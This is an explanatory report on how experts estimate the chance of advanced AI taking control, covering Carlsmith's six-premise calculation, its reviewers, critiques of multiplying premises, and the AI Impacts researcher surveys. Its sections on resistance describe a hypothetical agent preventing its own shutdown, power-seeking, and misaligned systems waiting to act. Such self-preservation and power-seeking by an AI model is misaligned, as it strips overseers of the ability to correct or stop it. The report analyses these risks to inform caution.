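# Could advanced AI take control from humans? What experts estimate, why they disagree, and the case for caution

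## What taking control would mean, and how to read a probability of it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive power over humanity's future. Some researchers, including some who build the most capable systems, think one could happen within years or decades, while others consider the idea close to fantasy. Many of them have estimated its probability, and published figures for a catastrophe caused by AI range from less than 0.01% to more than 99%.

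Some of that spread is real disagreement about the world, and some comes from people answering different questions and reporting the answers under the same name.

### Two questions inside one number

An estimate of the probability of takeover usually combines judgements about whether AI will exceed human abilities and whether it would then escape or resist human control. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, at which AI matches humans across most cognitive work, though studies define that threshold differently.

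Two people can give the same probability of AI taking control for different reasons, and the figure alone doesn't show which reasons they have. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 10% chance of taking control if it does, which gives a 5% chance overall. Another person is almost certain that superintelligence is coming but thinks engineers have a 95% chance of keeping it under control, and also ends up at about 5%. News of a large jump in AI abilities could raise the first person's estimate towards 10%, but it should leave the second person's unchanged.

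There has been more news of that kind since. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the news site Axios in September 2026 that AI models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (*Here's how AI could kill us all*). "Many" is well short of "nearly all", but a low estimate based only on slow progress is harder to defend than it was a few years ago. Low estimates now depend more on whether humans could keep control of such AI.

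The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence, lists three conditions for AI systems to slip out of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. The last two are easy to confuse. A customer-service chatbot might have a strong tendency to evade oversight but no means of doing so, while an agent with access to cloud computing could start new servers. People decide how much access to give AI systems, so those who read an estimate of the probability of takeover can change that probability, which they can't do for an earthquake.

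### Loss of control, takeover and extinction

Loss of control is a broader idea than AI taking control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower bar. It covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even temporarily. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition. They proposed sorting cases by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop, from "deviation", which is easily contained, through "bounded" loss of control, to "strict" loss of control, which means maximal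 and permanent harm such as extinction.

Any probability depends heavily on which losses of control are counted. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that partial losses of control happen in complex systems all the time and that societies can often absorb them. Someone who counts those could reasonably put the probability near 100%, while someone who expects the same events but counts only irreversible losses could put it at 1%.

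Takeover is loss of control in which the AI systems end up holding decisive power. Loss of control can also happen without takeover. For example, a program that copies itself across the world's servers faster than anyone can delete it is outside anyone's control, and removing it might be very expensive, but it does not hold decisive power.

An AI takeover doesn't have to kill anyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for cases in which people survive but can never regain control, in futures that range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. This is commonly called permanent disempowerment, where people live on, perhaps comfortably, but can't steer their collective future. It can happen even if no AI system resists human control. In what researchers call passive loss of control, people hand over one decision after another because the AI system decides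 faster or better, until nobody understands enough to take the decisions back.

Extinction doesn't require takeover. If people used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone, AI would have contributed to extinction while remaining under human control. Many estimates cover both outcomes with the term "existential catastrophe", which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person's probability of existential catastrophe therefore can't be lower than their probability of extinction, and it may be several times higher.

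### Why a system might resist being switched off

The case for expecting resistance starts from alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned, which can happen without malice or a dramatic mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

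Alignment and control are different. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, while a misaligned one may still be controllable if its safeguards are good enough. The worry is a misaligned system capable enough to get past those safeguards.

An AI system might try to take control because people could otherwise stop it from achieving its goal. Suppose a system's only goal is to get a warehouse's deliveries out on time over the coming year, and it can predict the effects of its actions. It forecasts that 95% of deliveries will be on time if it keeps running, and 40% if the staff switch it off and go back to doing the work by hand. If it ranks its plans by that measure alone, a plan that includes preventing the switch-off scores up to 55 percentage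 points higher than one that allows it, even though nothing in the calculation refers to survival or fear.

The comparison comes out the same way if the goal is curing a disease or proving theorems instead of making deliveries. It also holds for money, computing power and freedom from interference, since these help with almost any goal. Very different final goals therefore lead to the same intermediate ones, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence.

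The argument is weaker than it can sound because it depends on several conditions. It applies to a system that pursues an outcome over time, and much less to one that answers a question and stops. The system must also have some way to prevent its own shutdown, and its goal must give too little weight to letting people intervene, which is the problem alignment research tries to fix. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, objects that machines will have no desire for self-preservation unless somebody programs it in. This doesn't answer the warehouse example, which involves no such desire. His objection works better as a reason to doubt that anyone will build systems that pursue a single outcome so relentlessly.

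Experiments on existing systems don't settle whether AI could take control. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties relevant to loss of control, including self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the direction and quality of the evidence rather than a small probability. There was some positive evidence for most of the properties, but no study gave strong reason to expect its laboratory results to carry over to real use. The systems studied also date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict doesn't reflect what AI can do now.

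This reasoning predates modern AI. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and at some stage "to take control". The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described a draughts program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He warned that people may not know when to turn a fast machine off until it is too late, so they should make sure beforehand that the goal they give it is what they actually want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be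 better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". By 1970 Good doubted that an off switch would be enough. In a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he imagined the machine recommending its own operators and later replacing them with robots. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good wrote in 1998 that the word "survival" in the 1965 paper should probably read "extinction".

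### Where "p(doom)" came from

These early writers gave arguments but hardly any probabilities. The habit of attaching a number came much later, from online discussion. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk. The "p" stands for probability, and "doom" was half a joke. The term stayed within that community and among AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn the public about AI. Journalists then started routinely asking researchers and executives for their p(doom).

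The term "p(doom)" suits conversation better than analysis. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has given a figure of 10–20% but also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Critics add that people quote a p(doom) partly to show that they belong among those who take the risk seriously. Still, stating a gut feeling as a number rather than as "some risk" lets other people check what it implies.

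### What outcome, by when, and assuming what

To interpret a probability of AI takeover, a reader needs to know what outcome it covers, by what date, and what it assumes. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 50% probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability of an AI takeover specifically at about 20%, but lists of p(doom) figures usually give his as 50%. The ten years start when someone builds powerful AI, so the 50% has no calendar date. Both estimates are also conditional, meaning they assume that powerful AI is built. A reader who accepts the 20% but gives powerful AI only a 60% chance of arriving by 2050 should put the risk of takeover from AI built by then at about 12%.

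Assumptions about how much people will do to prevent a takeover are harder to spot. Some people estimate the probability given the precautions they expect governments and companies to take, while others estimate it as if everyone will carry on as now. Someone who expects people to change course can give a high figure of the second kind and still expect things to go well.

The horizon, meaning the period an estimate covers, can mislead even when the speaker states it plainly. Compare a 10% risk within ten years with a 5% risk within a hundred years. Both have real counterparts: the first is close to the figure in a public dispute of September 2026, and the second matches the median answer in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. At a glance, one is double the other. To put them on the same footing, assume that the risk is the same every year. If the total probability over *n* years is *P*,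 the chance of getting through all *n* years is 1 − *P*, and the yearly risk *r* is

$$r = 1-(1-P)^{1/n}$$

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance within ten years works out to about 1.05% a year, roughly twenty times the yearly risk implied by a 5% chance within a hundred years (about 0.05%).

| Stated estimate | Risk per year | Same yearly risk over 10 years | Same yearly risk over 100 years |
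|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within 10 years | 1.05% | 10% | 65% |
| 5% within 100 years | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

The 65% in the table assumes that a 10% risk in the next decade repeats every decade for a century, which few people who give that 10% believe. Many expect the risk to be concentrated around the arrival of superhuman systems and to fall afterwards, once people have either learned to control them or failed. Someone with that view could consistently give 10% for ten years and 12% for a hundred. A constant rate is useful for comparing estimates that cover different periods, but it is a poor forecast of how the danger will develop. The comparison shows that someone who spreads a 5% risk evenly over the century is far less worried about the next ten years than the headline figures suggest.

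### When a few answers are very high

Surveys have to reduce many answers to a single number, such as the median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted, or the mean, which is their sum divided by how many there are. The two are almost the same for the heights of adults, but they often differ for probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose nine people answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 30 and 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16%. If the last person had said 20% instead of 90%, the mean would have dropped to about 8%, and the median would still have been 5%.

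The median and the mean suit different purposes. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, and a few extreme answers have little effect on it. But it can hide disagreement. A group in which everybody says 5% has the same median as the nine people above, whose answers differ widely. The mean can be useful for making a decision. Somebody who thought each of the nine was equally likely to be right would have to act on a probability of 16%. This reasoning holds only if the person who said 90% deserves as much trust as each of the others.

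## Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, built from six premises

Few people who give a p(doom) show how they reached it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the whole calculation, with a separate probability for each of six premises. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, put the risk at about 5%. He raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

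Carlsmith estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems that seek power their designers never meant them to have. He excludes catastrophes that people cause with obedient AI. His estimate accounts for the chance that powerful AI won't arrive by then, since its arrival is the first premise, and for the precautions he expects people to take. Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply the probabilities to get the overall estimate.

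### The premises and the reasons for them

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and its model of the world is accurate enough to predict what would follow if it gained or lost power over people. This is less demanding than superintelligence, because the system can be worse than humans at many other tasks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans but is not strategically aware, because it models only the game.

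The first premise is that building APS systems will become possible and affordable by 2070. Carlsmith gave this a 65% probability, drawing on his colleagues' forecasts and on expert opinion. He thought it would be strangely confident to go below 10%.

Carlsmith put 80% on there being strong incentives to build AI systems that can plan. Running a company or a research programme requires choosing actions for their predicted effects, so AI that can't do this couldn't do a lot of valuable work. Planning might also emerge as a by-product of training a system to do something else very well. Most of the other 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do the same jobs. He took that possibility seriously because people have often guessed wrong about which human abilities a machine will need for a task.

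Carlsmith gave 40% to the third premise, that building APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Developers pick systems that score well on measured behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives behind it. In a toy example of where this can lead, OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding, and they learned to seize and lock blocks and ramps. Nobody was trying to discourage that, though, and Carlsmith thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system also only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually meets, which developers can partly control.

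If all of that holds, Carlsmith thought it 65% likely that deployed systems would seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expected the less careful developers to take the risk and pressure everyone else to follow. But smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings, and companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

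Getting from there to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans is a much bigger step, and he gave it 40%. A system that seeks power still has to obtain computing power, money and labour, often in secret, while opposed by people who have AI systems of their own. A frightening incident could also lead to recalls, bans and treaties. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and people have refrained from cloning humans. But shutting down one dangerous system doesn't help much if nobody knows how to build a safe one that can compete with it. Some misaligned systems might also behave well for years after deployment while they wait for a better chance to gain power.

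Carlsmith assigns a 95% probability to the last premise, that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that the AI systems would create a good future. He thinks it may eventually be right for humans to share power with AI, but that they should choose to do so deliberately.

### Multiplying them

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

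| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Illustration: first two premises at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 95% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder than misalignment that looks acceptable | 40% | 21% | 36% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 23% |
| It disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
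| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

The final column is an illustration, not Carlsmith's figure. In 2021 he judged that existing AI systems either didn't plan in the relevant sense or had little grasp of their strategic situation. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a reader in late 2026 might well put each of the first two premises at 95%. That would raise the total to about 9%. Certainty about both would raise it only to 9.9%, the product of the other four probabilities. Anyone who thinks the danger is far above 10% must disagree with Carlsmith about alignment or about whether people could contain the damage, or think that much of the risk lies outside his premises.

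He did think some of it does. For example, a developer might accidentally release a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases like this.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate was not very stable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, but he did not give new figures for the individual premises.

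### Where the reviewers parted from him

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the argument and give their own probabilities, and published twelve of the reviews. The reviewers' overall probabilities for 2070 ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%. The table shows the ten reviewers who gave separate figures for at least five of the premises. It also shows the combined figures of a group of superforecasters, who are people with top records in past forecasting tournaments. The company Good Judgment recruited them for a second round of reviews.

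| Reviewer | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment harder | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, 2021* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
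| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| *Superforecasters, 2023* | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
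| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The two reviewers at 2% reached that figure for different reasons. Wallace, a philosopher of physics, doubted that anyone could build such systems by 2070. The software engineer was fairly sure that somebody would, but expected early warnings to prevent any very large failure. Rapid progress in AI therefore weakens Wallace's low estimate more than the engineer's. If each now put the first premise at 95% and changed nothing else, Wallace's total would rise to about 16% and the engineer's would stay near 2%. Wallace might change other figures too, since he suspected that learning to build such systems and learning to understand their goals would go together.

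The superforecasters' low total also came from the later premises. They gave the first three a joint probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but gave the last three about 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought misaligned systems were more likely than he did, but were far more confident that people would stop them. They also put only a 40% probability on disempowerment being a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely an ethical question, and thinks he has less reason to defer to forecasters on it. After reading their reviews, he moved only slightly towards their view.

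Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a better argument that advanced systems would seek power at all, and Garfinkel also had doubts about instrumental convergence as Carlsmith stated it. Carlsmith later conceded part of the point, writing that high-level arguments for AI risk, including his own, rarely include a close analysis of the trade-offs facing a system that isn't yet all-powerful. Even if power would be useful to such a system, it might not try to seize it, because the attempt might fail and cooperating might serve it nearly as well. This makes the third and fourth premises harder to judge than the general case for instrumental convergence suggests.

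The highest total came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers regard catastrophe as close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI soon. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) argued that an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so the world is unlikely to get a warning on that scale. He also did not expect people to make good use of such a warning. COVID-19 was a warning about pandemics and cost around $10 trillion, but he saw no prospect of a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

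Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but he replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters, changed nuclear policy a great deal. He also imagined an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, and thought governments would respond with research bans and even threats of war. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought such a near miss very unlikely. So they disagree partly about how wide the gap is between an AI system that can do terrible damage and one that nobody can stop.

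### The objection to multiplying many steps

Soares also objected to the method. Suppose someone wants to seem "reasonably uncertain" and gives every step a probability of around 50%. With *n* steps the product is then

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. The answer depends on how finely the author slices the argument, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two figures. People in Soares's circle call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

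The choice of which side gets the chain matters too. Soares sketched an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the research community handles it competently. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival. The same cautious habit that produced a small chance of doom has now produced a large one. (The figures were made up to show the effect, and weren't his own.)

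Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. He had already reworked his argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only somewhat reassuring, since he knew the earlier answer when he chose the new numbers. His better reply is that some claims do require several separate things to happen. For example, it is unlikely that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, and treating this as one step would only hide how unlikely it is. He thought his own premises were close to necessary: AI has to become powerful, alignment has to fail, and people have to fail to correct it. Soares's conditions for survival are less strict, because humanity might survive with only two of them, or with none.

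The reviewers' figures give some support to both Carlsmith and Soares. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he said 65% when asked for an overall figure. The superforecasters' combined probabilities multiply to about 0.2%, while their direct answer was 1%, although part of that gap may come from multiplying medians. In both cases the product is lower than the direct answer, as Soares would predict. But Soares tried the six-premise version himself and got 69%, not far from the 77% he got with three premises, so a long chain can still give a high estimate if someone thinks the steps are likely. Most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% comes from their different beliefs about AI and governments.

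The remaining objection is that the premises are connected. Whatever makes the early ones come true, such as very rapid progress or general incompetence in the face of danger, may also make the later ones more likely. Each later probability should reflect this, but that is hard to do by intuition. Carlsmith told Soares that he was thinking of revising the disempowerment premise for this reason, since a world with a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to losing control. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to 80% would by itself bring his total estimate to just over 10%.

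Grossi (2025) made a similar point in *What are the odds?*, which examined a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their model, humanity is doomed only if every one of several layers of protection fails, so it multiplies probabilities as Carlsmith's calculation does. Grossi argued that someone with no idea how well the layers work should think doom more likely than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to each other. He also distinguished risk from uncertainty, which is a reason to doubt any single figure from such a model, high or low.

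### What one number per step hides

Carlsmith gave one probability for each premise but was unsure of all of them. This uncertainty matters because, when probabilities are multiplied, one low value greatly reduces the result and high values elsewhere can't make up for it. For example, four premises at 60% and a fifth at 10% give a product of about 1.3%, and even a sixth at 100% would not raise it.

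For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay also posted under the name Froolow, Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's six premises that assumed AGI would be invented. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while around one in twenty was above 50%. The figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers gave the same lopsided pattern.

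Bates took this to mean that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate. The results are indeed lopsided, but 1.6% is a poor guide to action because it is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results a lot of weight. The ordinary mean of the same simulation was about 9.6%. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. An insurer covering the catastrophe should price it at 25%, which is how often it would happen over many such cases, and would lose a lot of money by using the geometric mean of about 9%.

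For the ordinary mean, one number per step can be perfectly adequate. If what someone doesn't know about one step is unrelated to what they don't know about the others, then

$$E[p_1 p_2 \cdots p_6] = E[p_1]\,E[p_2]\cdots E[p_6]$$

where *E* stands for the mean. Uncertainty then spreads the possible results out without changing their average.

That condition probably fails, because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the next. If one respondent answers 10% at every step and another answers 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer mixes their answers step by step, the mean drops to 2.6%, because most of the mixtures contain several of the low answers. In the survey, keeping each respondent's answers together raised the mean from about 9.6% to 17.3%. Bates accepted that the method handles connected steps poorly, but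 thought the general pattern would hold.

In the simulation, one of the best ways to tell the safe worlds from the dangerous ones was whether people could contain an AI system that had started to seek power. Bates therefore wanted funders to spend less effort on refining the overall probability and more on that question. It corresponds to the disempowerment premise, which Carlsmith put at 40% and the superforecasters at 5%.

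## The surveys of thousands of AI researchers

Open Philanthropy picked Carlsmith's reviewers, so their estimates can't show what AI researchers in general think. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers responded, and the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad.

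Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in October 2025. That month Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered critics of the surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and described the 2024 results as "coming soon". Those results don't seem to have appeared since, so the latest published answers are more than three years old.

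### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in these six venues in 2022, and found working email addresses for 18,459. About 15% took part, compared with 17% in the 2022 survey. An analysis of 199 surveys suggests that around 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

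The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also sent each person an announcement beforehand and several reminders. The survey took a median of 16 minutes.

Most respondents saw only a random selection of the questions. This kept the survey short and let the team test wording. If two random groups answer different versions of a question and their answers clearly differ, the wording is almost certainly responsible, because the groups are otherwise alike.

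### What the researchers said about extinction and control

In 2023 each respondent got one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One covered any future advances in AI, and another was the same but limited to the next 100 years. The third covered only outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI, which is close to the subject of this report.

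| Cause and horizon | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points | 47% |
| Inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22 points | 20 points | 41% |

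The standard deviation and the interquartile range both measure how far apart the answers are. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers, so a range of 19 points with a median of 5% means even fairly typical respondents disagreed a lot. The means are two to four times the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

The median in the middle row is oddly high. It is twice the median for the general question, yet inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The gap between the means is also larger than chance would usually produce in random groups of this size. Naming a particular way for things to go wrong probably makes it easier to imagine. The 10% is therefore weak evidence that researchers consider loss of control especially dangerous. To be consistent, a person who gave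 10% to that question would have to give at least 10% to the general one too.

The 100-year limit made little difference. Either respondents expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

Almost everyone also got a broader question, which assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. AI Impacts defines HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

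Many of the optimists and pessimists in the survey didn't rule out the opposite extreme. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Few respondents seemed to have Carlsmith's argument in mind. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. More than 80% of respondents thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that some systems will seek power could still consistently put the risk of losing control at 10%, but the result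 suggests that many of the people who gave 5% or 10% were thinking of other routes to disaster, or of no particular route.

Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. One of the main arguments for that research is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. The survey also found that 55% blamed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of AI research.

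The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose something slower than the current pace and 39% something faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions were different, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether opinion has changed.

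### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

AI Impacts also asked, in two ways, when machines would be able to outdo people at everything. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, which is about tasks, and others for the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

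| Combined forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labor | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In all three surveys, respondents put full automation more than 60 years after HLMI. But jobs are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Full automation should therefore arrive by the time HLMI does, or shortly afterwards.

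Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups' answers differ, but they suggest several reasons. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about jobs first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured more physical work, or estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, though they were told to consider only feasibility.

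A smaller change in wording also changed the forecasts considerably. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach fixed levels, such as 50%. The others estimated the probability that HLMI would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 20 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

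The 2047 date combines the two. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged all the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes how Tom Adamczewski has since reworked the 2023 data and released the code, so others can try different methods.

The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 reflects a real change in opinion. In the year after the launch of ChatGPT, researchers came to expect human-level machines sooner. Wording can't explain the shift, since the questions stayed the same. The wider pool of conferences doesn't explain it either, because authors from the original two gave nearly the same dates as the rest.

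The 2023 respondents probably still underestimated the pace of AI progress. They gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics by about 2050, but AI systems have already solved several. Their 2047 forecast for human-level AI is also outdated.

The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date of HLMI changed. If researchers thought that having less time to prepare made disaster more likely, their estimates should have risen when they brought HLMI forward by 13 years. Instead, the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. Perhaps they thought signs that alignment was going well offset the extra danger. I find it at least as plausible that many people write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

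### Did worried people answer more often?

Only about a quarter of the 2023 respondents answered the question about extinction within 100 years, because the rest were not shown it. Critics of the surveys have cited that share as if the rest had skipped the question. The three versions of the question together had 2,637 respondents, or 95% of everyone who took part. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

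People who quit partway can't have changed the result much either, since 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts calculated a worst case in which everyone who dropped out or skipped an extinction question was among the least worried. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

The 85% who didn't take part are a more serious problem. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the survey would exaggerate the field's concern. The vague invitation limits this bias, though some recipients would have recognised the team's names or the earlier surveys it linked to. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond. But only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and that group should include nearly all of the safety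 researchers.

Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Someone who has barely considered the question is unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm about it. Those who had thought about it a lot gave 9%, which may mean that thinking about it raises people's estimates or that worried people think about it more.

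(The journal version has a table that seems to show a much bigger difference. It has 71% of those who had thought a lot giving more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. But the same paper gives the first group a median of 5% for that outcome, which is impossible if 71% of them said more than 10%. The table's figures for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes have probably been swapped, in which case the 71% should be 41%.)

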